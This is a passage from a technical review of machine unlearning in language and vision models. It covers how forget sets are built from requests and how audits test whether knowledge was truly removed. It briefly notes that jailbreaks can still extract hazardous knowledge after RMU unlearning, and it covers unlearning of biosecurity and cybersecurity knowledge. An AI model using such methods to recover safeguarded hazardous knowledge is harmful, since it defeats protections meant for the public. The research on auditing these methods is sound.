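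Someone who favours unlearning can also reply that the boundary doesn't have to be clean. Many hazardous details, such as the exact conditions for a step in a laboratory procedure, are rare and have few other uses, so removing them could sacrifice little useful knowledge. A determined expert might still reconstruct them from textbooks, but people with less skill or time might not, and making an attack harder is useful even if it remains possible. A company could accept the loss of some virology in a public model and offer the complete model to hospitals and laboratories.

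This reply works best for isolated facts and worst for skills. A programmer who checks software for security flaws uses the same skill as an intruder looking for a way in. No retain example can show a model how to find flaws for only one of these purposes, so a curator can't remove the model's ability to help intruders without also removing its ability to help programmers. For such skills, controlling who can use the model or what it may do for them is more promising than trying to make it forget.

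## Trials that start from a request instead of a ready-made forget set

A songwriter who wants a model to stop reciting a song can name the song and supply the lyrics, but can't say which training documents contain them. Most of the experiments described so far started with a ready-made forget set. A few recent studies start with the request and test what happens when a search engine or a language model chooses the examples.

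Xu and colleagues distinguish between the person who makes a removal request, the party that approves it and the operator who carries it out. In these studies, the procedure that picks the examples also helps determine what the request means.

### When a model can recite a song

In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, researchers at Stanford University introduce CleanSlate, a benchmark for requests to stop reproducing particular works. It contains 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 charts of 1970 to 2025 and 50 books, mostly from Project Gutenberg. Each request is narrower than a request to remove a concept. The model should stop continuing the work's text word for word, but still know what the work is about and be able to continue other works.

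To measure this, the researchers slide a window along each work, ten characters at a time. The first 100 characters, x, are the prompt, and the next 100, z, are the continuation. A passage is *extractable* if the model gives z a probability of at least 0.001 after x, so that 1,000 sampled continuations would include the exact text at least once on average. The threshold is stricter than it looks, because this probability is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each token of z in turn. If 100 characters make about 25 tokens, the model must give each correct token a probability of about 0.76 on average, since 0.76²⁵ is about 0.001.

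A work is eligible for a request if at least 5% of its passages are extractable from the model in question. The researchers drew 50 eligible works for each of six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, except Olmo-3-7B, for which only 38 works qualified. For Llama 3.1 8B, the requested works contained 599 extractable passages, and the other works contained 11,130.

A passage can be extractable even if the model never saw it. Two of the models gave high probabilities to parts of The Weeknd's "Drive", although both are older than the song. Its chorus is so repetitive that the prompt nearly contains the continuation.

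### Where the words of a song are

Lyrics appear in many places besides lyrics websites. The words of "Never Gonna Give You Up" appear in a Python file, a newspaper report about a flash mob, a programming forum answer that uses them as filler text, and a sandwich review. In the *midtraining* corpus, which developers use late in training, the researchers found matches for the song in at least 147 documents. Exact matches of five or more words covered 94.2% of the song, and those of 25 or more words covered 56.4%.

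Song lyrics can also include older text. About 20% of The Weeknd's "Red Terror" appears in a corpus that predates the song, counting only exact matches of at least seven words, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. If a curator puts the poem in the forget set, the model may forget the poem, but if the curator leaves it out, the model may still be able to continue the quoted lines.

Such counts miss copies with different capitalization or line breaks, so they understate how widely a text has spread. They also don't show which documents the model learned the text from.

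### Four ways to choose the examples

CleanSlate compares four automatic curators. Two use BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. One searches part of a pretraining corpus and the other the midtraining corpus, and each takes the 100 best segments for every requested work. The third finds the longest passages of the work that appear verbatim in the midtraining corpus and takes the text around them. All three split what they find into pairs of a 100-character prompt and a 100-character continuation, with at most 128 pairs per work.

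The fourth curator, *evaluation-aware*, uses every passage of the requested works, including those the researchers use to test the model. They intended it as a stress test, not a practical method. It is less artificial than it sounds, though, because a copyright owner has the text and could divide it into passages in much the same way.

The table shows averages over the six models after unlearning with SimNPO. The first two columns of figures give the net reduction in extractable passages. The last two give the percentage-point changes in scores on questions about the content of the works and on six tests of general ability.

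| Source of the forget set | Requested works | Other works | Content questions | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, pretraining corpus | 21.4% | 23.4% | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| BM25, midtraining corpus | 20.5% | 26.1% | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Exact matches, midtraining corpus | 21.6% | 26.2% | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| The test passages themselves | 99.4% | 86.3% | −6.5 | −5.5 |

With the retrieved examples, the models lost slightly more of the other works than of the requested ones, but results varied widely between models. When BM25 retrieved the examples from the pretraining corpus, Olmo-3-32B lost 43.1% of the extractable passages in the requested works and 30.8% of those in the others. Llama 3.1 8B lost 28.9% in the requested works and 51.2% in the others. Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B barely changed.

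The test passages suppressed the requested works almost completely, but the suppression was even less selective than the table suggests. When the researchers separated songs from books, requested songs had lost 99.6% of their extractable passages and other songs 99.5%, so among songs the removed concept was close to "song lyrics". Books outside the request had lost 66.9%, so the whole difference between requested and other works seems to come from the books.

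The researchers suggest that this happened because different works share phrases in the training data. A simpler explanation is the retain set, which in every run was the same 1,646 extracts from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The rule "don't continue song lyrics" fits the forget and retain sets as well as "don't continue these 50 works" does. Lyrics from songs outside the request would have been crossed retain examples, but the researchers kept the retain set fixed to isolate the effect of the forget set. We don't know whether a better retain set would have made the suppression selective.

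A company might not mind if its model also stopped reciting other copyrighted songs, but the loss matters here mainly because it shows how far the removal spread beyond the request.

Unlearning reduced the models' ability to recite the works more than their knowledge of what the works contain. The benchmark tests this knowledge with 12,088 questions, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep. When the test passages were the forget set, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell 21.9 points from 34.7%, but no other model's fell more than about 6 points.

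### Is the fault in the examples or the algorithm?

*What to Forget in Unlearning?* reports in its abstract on the ICML 2026 conference site that search often yields forget sets "that lead to weak suppression". The paper's own comparison shows that this depends on the algorithm. The researchers tested each forget set on three of the models with SimNPO, RMU and a method called UNDIAL.

UNDIAL trains the model to imitate a frozen copy of the original, after lowering the copy's score for each correct token in the forget text by a constant, here 10. This divides that token's odds by about 22,000. Each cell in the table gives the reduction for requested works, then for other works.

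| Source of the forget set | SimNPO | UNDIAL | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, pretraining corpus | 10.5% / 18.7% | 98.2% / 83.5% | 32.8% / 35.5% |
| BM25, midtraining corpus | 6.8% / 20.1% | 92.9% / 86.5% | 37.4% / 48.2% |
| Exact matches, midtraining corpus | 7.9% / 20.6% | 84.5% / 79.0% | 34.8% / 44.3% |
| The test passages themselves | 100% / 84.9% | 100% / 84.1% | 67.5% / 66.1% |

UNDIAL suppressed the requested works almost completely using examples from the pretraining corpus, so those examples were good enough for the task. Switching to the exact test passages added less than 2 points with UNDIAL, but raised suppression from 10.5% to 100% with SimNPO. The quality of a forget set therefore has to be judged for the specific algorithm that will use it.

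SimNPO's formula suggests a reason. Let $\bar\ell$ be the model's average loss per token on a forget passage, which is low for text it has memorised. In CleanSlate's version of the method, the passage's influence on an update is proportional to

$$\frac{2}{1+e^{\beta\bar\ell}},\qquad \beta=2.$$

For a passage at the extraction threshold, $\bar\ell$ is about 0.28 and this weight is 0.73. For ordinary text with a loss of 2.5 per token, the weight is 0.013, more than fifty times smaller. Much of the retrieved text is the material around quotations in reviews and news reports, which the model has probably not memorised. SimNPO would then give it very little weight, although unfamiliar text has larger raw gradients, which would make up for part of the difference. UNDIAL has no such weighting. This could also explain why the larger models, which tend to memorise more, responded more strongly, but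 the researchers didn't test it.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the algorithms, because their settings also differed. SimNPO made one pass through the forget set with a forget loss weight of 0.125, while UNDIAL made two passes with a weight of 1. SimNPO might have suppressed more with stronger settings.

RMU's average of 32.8% with the pretraining examples is misleading because none of the three models was partly and selectively unlearned. Llama 3.1 8B lost 97.0% of the requested passages, but its accuracy on school mathematics also fell from about 51% to 2%. The other two models hardly changed.

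The forget sets also differed in size, and a larger set meant more updates because the number of passes was fixed. For Llama 3.1 8B, the set retrieved from the pretraining corpus had 2,901 examples and the set of test passages had 8,513. For Olmo-3-32B, the two sets had 2,737 and 67,323 examples, respectively. Some of the advantage of the test passages could come from this extra training.

The size of the forget set is unlikely to explain all of the difference. With SimNPO on Qwen3-8B, the midtraining search produced more than twice as many examples as the pretraining search (6,326 compared with 2,772), but suppression rose only from 1.6% to 2.3%. Using the 10,128 test passages raised it to 100%. With UNDIAL, the smallest retrieved set worked best. Pal and colleagues' coreset effect also suggests that the number of examples matters less than one might expect.

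When both methods used the test passages, SimNPO lowered the three models' average on the general tests by 5.1 points, while UNDIAL left it about the same. But every combination that strongly suppressed the requested works also strongly suppressed the other works. Something all the runs shared, such as a retain set without lyrics, could explain this.

CleanSlate uses a search formula to select the documents that belong to a song, based on similar wording. Its choice of WikiText does not define the boundary between that song and others.

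### Working back from unwanted predictions

A requester may find it easier to show what the model does wrong than to describe the training data that caused it. In *The forget-set identification problem* (D'Angelo, Gullo and Stilo, 2025), the requester supplies an *unwanted set*, such as photographs of themselves that the model should no longer recognise. The company supplies a *wanted set*, on which predictions should stay the same. Neither set has to come from the training data. The task is to find the training examples whose removal would achieve both goals.

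Let $M_D$ be the model trained on the data D, and let $M_{D\setminus D_f}$ be a model retrained without the forget set $D_f$. With unwanted set $D_u$ and wanted set $D_w$, the problem is

$$\max_{D_f\subseteq D}\;\sigma\big(M_D,\,M_{D\setminus D_f},\,D_w\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \big|M_{D\setminus D_f}(u)-M_D(u)\big|\ge T\;\;\text{for every }u\in D_u.$$

The function σ measures how similar the two models' predictions are on the wanted set. The threshold T sets how much each unwanted prediction has to change. In classification, any change of class is enough.

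Checking one candidate $D_f$ directly requires retraining the model, and n training examples have 2ⁿ possible subsets. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that finding $D_f$ is NP-hard by showing that any instance of the knapsack problem, a standard hard problem about packing valuable items under a weight limit, can be rewritten as an instance of this one.

Their practical method avoids retraining during the search. It gives each training example t a score α(t, z) for its contribution to the original model's prediction on an example z. It then sets $b_t$ to 1 for each example it puts in the forget set and to 0 for the rest, and solves

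$$\min_{b}\;\sum_{t\in D}\sum_{w\in D_w}b_t\,\alpha(t,w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{t\in D}b_t\,\alpha(t,u)\ge T\;\;\text{for every }u\in D_u.$$

The selected examples' total contribution to each unwanted prediction must reach a threshold T, while their contribution to the wanted predictions must be as small as possible. This resembles the set-cover problem that Goldman and Kearns's teacher faced, but with unwanted predictions to cover instead of rival concepts.

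D'Angelo and colleagues scored the result by retraining models from scratch. In the simplest test on CIFAR-10, the unwanted set was 1,000 images from one class and the wanted set was 1,000 images from the other classes. Retraining changed 99.9% of the unwanted predictions and preserved 96.5% of the wanted ones. A simple method that removed the training images most similar to the unwanted ones changed only 55.4% of the unwanted predictions and preserved only 65.7% of the wanted ones.

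The forget sets were surprisingly large, however. Those for CIFAR-10 averaged 19,266 images, although the dataset has only 6,000 images per class, so more than two thirds of the removed images must have come from classes that nobody had asked to remove. A person who noticed that the unwanted images were all frogs, for example, could have listed just the frog images.

On CIFAR-100, the average forget set had about 17,000 images, while each class has 600. The retrained model kept 99.3% of the wanted predictions, but its accuracy on separate test images fell by 15 points. Losing one class out of 100 could explain at most one of those points. The wanted set had only 100 images to represent 99 classes, so it did little to protect most of what the model had learned.

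The method also did worse when the requests conflicted. When the wanted set for CIFAR-10 included some images from the unwanted class, only 69.5% of the unwanted predictions changed. On a small dataset of wine ratings, simpler methods gave a better balance in two of the three settings.

The requester and the company set the boundary through the predictions they list, and the contribution scores determine where it falls between those examples. The difficulty of specifying a concept through examples therefore moves from the forget set to the list of predictions. The method is also hard to scale because it needs a score for every pairing of a training example with a wanted or unwanted prediction. The CIFAR-10 search took about 18 minutes, but CleanSlate describes similar calculations over trillions of tokens as an open challenge.

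### A textbook written from a keyword

To build a forget set for a field of knowledge, a curator can have a model write new examples instead of taking them from the training data. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, the only input is a keyword such as "biosecurity". GPT-4o-mini divides the field into ten subdomains and writes 20 bullet points on each subdomain for each of four audiences, from elementary-school pupils to PhD students. It then writes five textbook chapters for each of the 800 points. The 20,000 longest sentences become the forget set.

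The concept to remove now covers whatever GPT-4o-mini includes under "biosecurity". A chapter for elementary-school children is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, so the forget set probably contains much harmless material. As with the biology papers in WMDP, unlearning that removes this material is working as specified.

The researchers compared the textbook with three alternatives: WMDP's expert-made set, web text that GPT-4o-mini judged relevant, and a plain list of key facts that GPT-4o-mini wrote. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions after unlearning with RMU. Guessing gives 25%.

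| Forget set | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| Expert-made | 30.9% | 27.8% |
| Textbook | 30.9% | 49.2% |
| Filtered web text | 31.7% | 56.7% |
| List of key facts | 45.7% | 71.2% |

The textbook matched the experts' set on Mistral but removed much less from Llama 3, where the list of key facts had no effect. Across two models and three unlearning methods, the experts' set did better on a combined score for forgetting and general ability in five of six biosecurity comparisons and four of six cybersecurity comparisons. Calling the results "comparable" is therefore fair for cybersecurity but generous for biosecurity.

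A forget set curated by experts can also damage abilities outside the target subject. When Mistral was made to unlearn cybersecurity with a method called representation rerouting, the experts' set reduced its accuracy on school mathematics from 50.2% to 3.7%, while the textbook reduced it to 47.7%.

For Harry Potter, a generated textbook worked better than excerpts from the novels. The researchers measured forgetting with multiple-choice questions about the stories, and a textbook states such facts more directly than dialogue. The result is useful for requests to make the model forget the stories, but it is little evidence about requests like those in CleanSlate, where the model has to stop reciting the text, because the test did not measure recitation.

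Chapters that GPT-4o-mini wrote directly, without first listing subdomains and bullet points, worked less well and were less varied. This agrees with earlier evidence that variety in the forget examples helps, although the extra steps may also have improved coverage of the subject.

### Requests that consist of a name

*RWKU*, the benchmark that supplies a name but no texts, uses 200 famous people as its targets. The researchers chose people partly because they think the boundary of such a target is clear.

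In the researchers' example, a model that has forgotten Stephen King should no longer know who wrote *The Shining* but should still know who plays Jack Torrance in the film. That is a reasonable choice, but another requester might want the model to forget the film adaptations too. To find facts the model should keep, the researchers followed links from each person's Wikipedia page, then filtered the results by popularity and with GPT-4. The unlearning method's score depends on these decisions, but the method is never given them.

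The researchers compared passages from Wikipedia with forget sets that the original model had written. The table gives word-overlap scores after gradient ascent, for questions about the target and about nearby subjects.

| Forget set | Llama 3 8B: target | Llama 3 8B: nearby | Phi-3 Mini: target | Phi-3 Mini: nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 79.6 | 90.7 | 51.8 | 58.3 |
| The model's own passages | 41.9 | 79.0 | 21.6 | 50.2 |
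| Wikipedia passages | 41.4 | 68.1 | 42.2 | 54.6 |

On Llama 3, passages from Wikipedia and passages generated by the model produced the same amount of forgetting, but the generated passages did less damage to related knowledge. On Phi-3, the generated passages produced much more forgetting and slightly more damage. The researchers suggest that Wikipedia includes more irrelevant material, while the text a model generates is closer to what it has learned.

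The style of the passages may also have affected the results. Gradient ascent on the Wikipedia passages raised Llama 3's loss on unrelated passages from 230 to 766, while gradient ascent on passages the model had generated left that loss at 231. Training on encyclopedia articles in this way may have damaged the model's ability to predict encyclopedic prose in general.

The researchers also tried instructing the model to behave as if it had forgotten the person, without changing its parameters. Llama 3's score on the target fell to 12.8, but its score on nearby subjects also fell, to 55.7. The model had to infer from the name what to withhold, and it withheld much more than the benchmark's designers wanted.

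Later studies have built quite different forget and retain sets from the same names. *RepSelect* (2026) uses 801 passages about the first ten people as the forget set and 658 passages about the next ten as the retain set. The two sets match in style and topic, so the retain set rules out the interpretation "forget biographies of famous people". *GONE* (2026) uses up to 5,000 prompts and responses about the targets as forget examples, but takes its 3,000 retain examples from RWKU's tests of general ability, reasoning, truthfulness, factual knowledge and fluency. Most of those have little to do with the lives of particular people, so they do much less to rule out that interpretation. Results for two methods on the same names can therefore be based on different specifications of what to forget.

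### Asking the model what it knows

*Confess What You Know* measures the harm caused by forget-set misalignment, the mismatch between a forget set and what the model has learned, in a controlled experiment with 20 of TOFU's invented authors. The researchers taught a Llama 2 model ten facts about each author. They then trained it to forget five of those facts, either alone or together with five facts it had never learned. The table shows the average probability of the correct answer after 60 steps of gradient ascent.

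| Facts tested | Before unlearning | Request with known facts only | Request with unlearned facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known but left out of the request | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

When the request covered only known facts, the omitted facts about the same authors became only slightly less likely than facts about other authors. The model forgot the five listed facts about a person and suffered some general damage, but it did not forget the person more broadly. Adding facts the model had never learned to the request hardly improved the intended forgetting and did much more damage elsewhere.

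The researchers trace this damage to the gradients. Let K be the known facts in the forget set F, and N the facts the model never learned. For one small step of size η, the rise in the loss on retained facts is approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{retain}}\approx\eta\,\frac{|K|}{|F|}\,g_K\cdot g_{\text{retain}}+\eta\,\frac{|N|}{|F|}\,g_N\cdot g_{\text{retain}},$$

where each g is the average gradient of the loss on that set. In their measurements, the second product was far larger than the first. The model has no specific memory of the facts in N, so pushing their probability down mostly changes parameters that it uses for other answers as well.

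Their remedy, CONFS, builds the forget set from the target model's own answers. The model gets a name and a request to list everything it remembers. GPT-4o splits the model's claims into single facts, and follow-up questions elicit details, such as the publication year of a book the model has mentioned. GPT-4o then turns each fact into one or two questions. The target model answers each question five times, and the procedure discards facts that the model tends to contradict.

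For the 20 TOFU authors, CONFS produced 300 questions. Under a strict comparison, these covered 37.8% of the 400 question-and-answer pairs used in training, and 43.0% of the questions matched something in the training set. A set built in the style of *RWKU* had 4,000 questions but covered only 15.8% of the pairs. The comparison somewhat understates CONFS's coverage, because one training answer may contain several facts that CONFS splits into separate questions. For more than half of the pairs it missed, the CONFS set included at least one component. Even so, the model's output did not include everything it had learned.

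After gradient ascent, the average probability of the correct answer about a forgotten author was 0.37 with CONFS and 0.30 with the full training set. For retained authors, it was 0.62 with CONFS and 0.33 with the full training set. With the generated set, the model therefore forgot somewhat less and retained much more. The gain was much smaller for ten famous people from *RWKU*. With gradient ascent, the score on direct questions about the target was 0.060 with CONFS and 0.065 with RWKU's own passages.

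CONFS cannot check whether a consistent answer is true, so false claims that the model repeats reliably also go into the forget set. The researchers accept this because the model would still output those claims to users. The forget set therefore covers whatever the model outputs consistently when prompted with the name.

That may suit a private individual who wants a model to stop talking about them, but it suits public figures less well. For Donald Trump, CONFS generated questions about his birth date and his father's name, but also about which trade agreement replaced NAFTA and which Middle East agreements his administration brokered in 2020. A model that forgot all the answers would know less about recent history as well as about Trump. The procedure can show that the model knows these facts, but someone still has to decide which of them the request covers.

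## Audits of what was removed

An unlearned model may fail questions about a concept it was meant to forget because it has lost the concept, because it has lost only a shortcut for answering them, or because it still contains the knowledge but no longer uses it in its answers. An auditor can test the model's answers, inspect its internal features, or compare it with a retrained model. Each check rules out different explanations.

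### Testing the concept and the shortcut separately

To find out whether the model lost a shortcut, an auditor can test four groups of prompts, one for each combination of concept present or absent and shortcut present or absent. Suppose the forget set for the Potter books consisted mainly of quiz questions, so the quiz format is the suspected shortcut. The table gives invented accuracies for three unlearned models. The original model scored 90% on every group.

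| Prompts (invented figures) | Lost the concept | Lost the shortcut | Lost both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potter, quiz question | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Potter, conversation | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Other subject, quiz question | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Other subject, conversation | 90% | 90% | 90% |

All three models would score the same on the first and last groups, so only the crossed examples in the middle two groups distinguish them.

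Real scores are rarely this clean, so it helps to calculate how much of the loss goes with each feature. Let L be the fall in accuracy for a group. Its first subscript is 1 if the concept is present and its second is 1 if the shortcut is present. Then

$$C=\tfrac12\big[(L_{11}+L_{10})-(L_{01}+L_{00})\big],\qquad S=\tfrac12\big[(L_{11}+L_{01})-(L_{10}+L_{00})\big],$$

$$I=L_{11}-L_{10}-L_{01}+L_{00}.$$

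C is the effect of the concept, S is the effect of the shortcut, and I is their interaction. The model that lost the concept has C = 80 and S = 0, and the model that lost the shortcut has C = 0 and S = 80. The model that lost both has C = S = 40, as does a model that lost only Potter facts in quiz form. Their interactions differ, with I = −80 for the model that lost both and I = +80 for the model that lost only Potter facts in quiz form.

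As in the paraphrase tests, the auditor needs scores from before unlearning and should score each group by its worst wording. The test still covers only suspected shortcuts. With five possible shortcuts, there are 2⁶ = 64 groups, and testing one shortcut at a time would miss a model that lost a particular combination.

### Test sets generated from a name

Writing prompts for all these groups by hand takes a lot of work. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) reports that researchers who remove concepts from image generators often test on a limited set of concepts with simple, direct prompts. *Automating Evaluation of Diffusion Model Unlearning with (Vision-) Language Model World Knowledge* (Yeats, Hannan and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that produces a broader test from the concept's name alone.

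The tool prompts a language model three times for ten concepts close to the target and removes duplicates. It then prompts the model to rank the combined list by closeness, three times in shuffled order, and keeps the ten with the best average rank. For each concept, the original and the unlearned image generator produce 30 images, and the tool measures how different the two sets are.

Yeats and colleagues tested generators that had unlearned "Formula 1 car". In every comparison, concepts that a language model ranked as closer to the target tended to be damaged more. The pattern was similar when the target was Mickey Mouse, with Donald Duck, Goofy and Winnie the Pooh among the concepts most affected.

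The tool also generates indirect prompts, which misspell the target or describe it without naming it. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, then classifies each resulting image as the target or one of the ten nearby concepts. After one method had unlearned Mickey Mouse, every indirect prompt produced a higher rate of images labelled as Mickey than the plain name did, and for half of these prompts the rate was about 30 percentage points higher. After another method had unlearned Van Gogh's style, some indirect prompts raised the rate for that style by 60 to 80 points.

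These results show that testing with only the concept's name can overstate forgetting, but they don't measure how much knowledge remained, because CLIP had to choose one of eleven labels. A model trained without Mickey Mouse could still draw a cartoon mouse in red shorts from a description, and CLIP would probably label it as Mickey. Giving that model the same prompts would show how many of the images depend on remaining knowledge.

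Mahan and colleagues extended the approach to language models in *Evaluating and Enhancing Generative Model Unlearning with LLM World Knowledge*, a workshop paper in CVF's *Machine Unlearning for Vision* (2026). Their tool sorts related concepts by type. For Harry Potter, "siblings" include *The Lord of the Rings* and Narnia, unique attributes include Quidditch and Voldemort, and attributes shared with other subjects include broomsticks and potions. Broomsticks are a natural source of crossed examples, because a story about a witch from another book has the broomstick without Harry Potter.

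These lists also need checking. The tool puts Hogwarts both among the attributes unique to Harry Potter, which the model should presumably forget, and among the things that merely appear alongside it.

Mahan and colleagues also added generated siblings to the retain set. With Llama 3.1 8B and NPO, this protected other kinds of related knowledge but made the model forget less of the target. An auditor should therefore generate the test separately from any examples used in unlearning, as Mahan and colleagues did. In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues instead generate audit questions from a knowledge graph, a network of facts and the connections between them.

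### Retraining on some of the removed facts

A model that fails every prompt about the Potter books may still contain the facts. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) test for this by randomly dividing the facts to be removed into two sets, T and V, and making the model unlearn both. They then retrain it on T and measure its accuracy on V. If the facts in V return even though they can't be inferred from T, the model must still have contained them.

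Their definition of removal is stricter than a wrong answer. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If a model has really lost the answer, its parameters after unlearning should be no different from what they would have been if the true year had been 1949, apart from chance. Formally, if Y is the answer, θ is the original parameters and U is the unlearning method, the mutual information must be zero:

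$$I\big(U(\theta);Y\big)=0.$$

This quantity measures how much the unlearned parameters reveal about Y. Nobody can calculate it for a large model, so accuracy on V is a practical substitute.

The test depends on the facts being independent of one another. Deeb and Roger used the years of major twentieth-century events, for example, and removed overlapping questions from WMDP. For each dataset they retrained on 628 questions and tested on 157 others. The unlearning texts were plain prose, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions. Retraining can therefore also teach the model the format, so they gave the original model the same retraining and compared the two:

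$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on }T}{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the original model after retraining on }T}.$$

For facts that Llama 3 8B learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods: gradient ascent with a retain loss, RMU, and training on wrong answers. The retain loss doesn't seem to be the reason these rates were so high. Even when Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on retained knowledge fell to 25%, accuracy on the forgotten years was still high after retraining.

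For invented people's birthdays, which the model had learned by fine-tuning, the recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. Guessing among four answer options gives 25% accuracy, so if the original model scored 90%, a model that had lost every fact would have a recovery rate of about 28%. The other two methods may therefore have removed most of the birthdays. Experiments with invented facts, such as those in TOFU, could make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from pretraining, although Deeb and Roger tested only one dataset of this kind.

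The facts that come back after retraining can also reveal which concept was removed. If retraining on some Potter facts restores others in every format, the model had probably learned not to talk about the books. If it restores others only in quiz form, the suppression was tied to that format. Similarly, Yoon and colleagues found that questions of the same form brought back forgotten names.

A low recovery rate would not prove that the facts were removed, because unlearning could hide each one separately, so that exposing one wouldn't expose the rest. Deeb and Roger tried to create this situation by fine-tuning only the first half of a model's layers on the birthdays, then unlearning some of them by changing only the second half. The retain set contained other birthdays, so the model had to hide particular people's birthdays rather than birthdays in general. After unlearning, accuracy was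 35% on the forgotten birthdays and 82% on the retained ones, but retraining soon raised accuracy on the forgotten ones to 83%. The test therefore detected hidden facts in one difficult case. It is much harder to apply to skills such as programming, which can't easily be divided into independent parts.

### What a linear probe can show

Auditors can also look for surviving information in the model's features with a linear probe like the one Kwon and colleagues used for backgrounds. The probe calculates w·φ(x) + b from the features φ(x) of an input. The auditor chooses the weights w and the constant b so that the result is positive when a property, such as water in the background, is present and negative when it is absent. If the probe classifies new images accurately, the features contain information about the background in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

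A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Suppose a classifier's score for "waterbird" is 3φ₁ + 0φ₂, where φ₁ represents the shape of the bird and φ₂ represents the background. A probe could read the background perfectly from φ₂, but changing the background would not affect the score.

An unsuccessful probe is also hard to interpret. The property may be present in a form that a weighted sum can't extract, or the information may be stored in the parameters without showing up in the features. Deeb and Roger report that probes don't reach high accuracy on models unlearned with RMU, although people can still extract the knowledge with *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. A fall in probe accuracy can also reflect general damage to the model, which Kwon and colleagues could not rule out with their single probe.

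### Restoring a shortcut

The *Association Restoration Test* (ART) checks whether a classifier can still use a shortcut that a probe can detect. The work studies methods that try to remove the shortcut and keep the class. The same measurement would help after an attempt to remove the class, because it can show whether a shortcut that seems to have disappeared still affects the model's answers.

ART has three steps:

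1. *Find.* Within one class, such as waterbirds, it compares the average features of images with and without the shortcut. The difference gives a direction $u_c$. ART partly removes the component that separates the classes, so that the direction mainly reflects the background.
2. *Gate.* It ignores the direction if the two groups overlap too much along it or contain too few images.
3. *Restore.* It amplifies each image's component along the direction and passes the changed features to the model's original last layer.

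If h is an image's features and μ_c is the average for its class, the changed features are

$$h'=h+\beta\,\big(u_c\cdot(h-\mu_c)\big)\,u_c .$$

With the usual setting of β = 2, the component along the shortcut triples. ART strengthens whatever trace of the old background is in the features rather than inserting a new one.

The researchers tested ResNet-50 models on three datasets with two classes each. In one, SpuCoDogs, most small dogs are indoors and most big dogs are outdoors. The table gives the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of dog size and setting, and the share of dogs in unusual settings that the model assigned to the size typical of that setting. The researchers had adapted the last four methods to make the setting harder to predict from the features. The figures after restoration are calculated from the changes the researchers report.

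| Model | Worst group: before | Worst group: after ART | Shortcut errors: before | Shortcut errors: after ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 33.4% | 2.0% | 65.7% | 97.7% |
| Retrained on balanced groups | 77.4% | 75.2% | 13.2% | 3.2% |
| NegGrad+ | 70.6% | 34.4% | 26.8% | 61.2% |
| SCRUB | 55.8% | 10.0% | 44.2% | 88.6% |
| SalUn | 68.0% | 23.6% | 29.6% | 69.9% |
| SSD | 64.6% | 43.6% | 31.8% | 52.3% |

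All four unlearning methods improved the model's ordinary answers, but ART brought back many of the shortcut errors. ART had little effect on the model retrained on balanced groups. Amplifying random directions changed worst-group accuracy by only about 0.1 points on average, so general disruption of the features can't explain why the errors returned.

Probes could not have shown this difference. On SpuCoDogs, a linear probe identified the setting within each class with 95.1% accuracy for the ordinary model and an average of 95.2% for the methods tested. The researchers therefore suggest interpreting the two checks together:

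| | ART has little effect | ART brings the shortcut back |
|---|---|---|
| Probe can read the shortcut | Present, but disconnected from the answer | Suppressed, but still usable |
| Probe can't read the shortcut | Possibly deleted | Missed by the probe |

Nearly all the methods fell in the top row. The researchers place DFR, which retrains only the last layer, closer to "disconnected" in several settings, but some of its figures are inconsistent. The reported changes for DFR on Waterbirds imply 55.4% shortcut errors and 72.1% accuracy on the worst group. With two classes, every shortcut error is a wrong answer, so that accuracy can't be above 44.6%. The figures in the table above don't have this problem.

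The size of the effect also depends on the settings. On CelebA, a dataset of faces in which hair colour is correlated with gender, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 32.2 points when ART removed half of the component that separates the classes, but by only 1.9 points when it removed all of it. Part of the effect could therefore come from pushing images towards the wrong class in general. But moving the features only along the class direction increased shortcut errors by 1.5 points, compared with 17.6 for ART, so this can't be the whole explanation. Comparisons between methods at the same setting are more informative than the size of any one fall.

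A model can also pass ART with its features intact. Retraining only the last layer of the NegGrad+ model for SpuCoDogs, on both ordinary and restored features, reduced the drop in worst-group accuracy under ART from 36.2 points to 4.4. A small drop shows that this particular change to the features doesn't bring the shortcut back, but another change might.

### Restoring a single number

A restoration test can mislead in the other direction if it makes the model output the forgotten concept for every input. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) show this in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, using a network small enough to trace completely. The network compresses 16 features into four numbers and reconstructs all 16 from them. The researchers trained it to stop outputting one feature, B, while still outputting the others.

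In their main case, B shares an axis with another feature, A, and the two point in opposite directions. The network first calculates a score for B. For an input of size m that contains only one of the features, this score is

$$z_B=\begin{cases}q\,m+b & \text{if the input is B}\\ -q\,m+b & \text{if the input is A,}\end{cases}$$

where q is positive and b is the bias. The network outputs the score if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppression can therefore work by lowering b until the score is nearly always negative. B still raises the score, but the output stays at zero.

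Samanta and colleagues kept the compressing half of the network fixed during suppression, then restored b, a single number, to its old value. This partly recovered the ability to detect B. They measured the result with AUROC, the probability that a random input containing B gets a higher output than one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. Averaged over 100 networks, AUROC rose from 0.505 to 0.815. At a threshold with about 1% false alarms, the networks detected B in 35.5% of the inputs that contained it.

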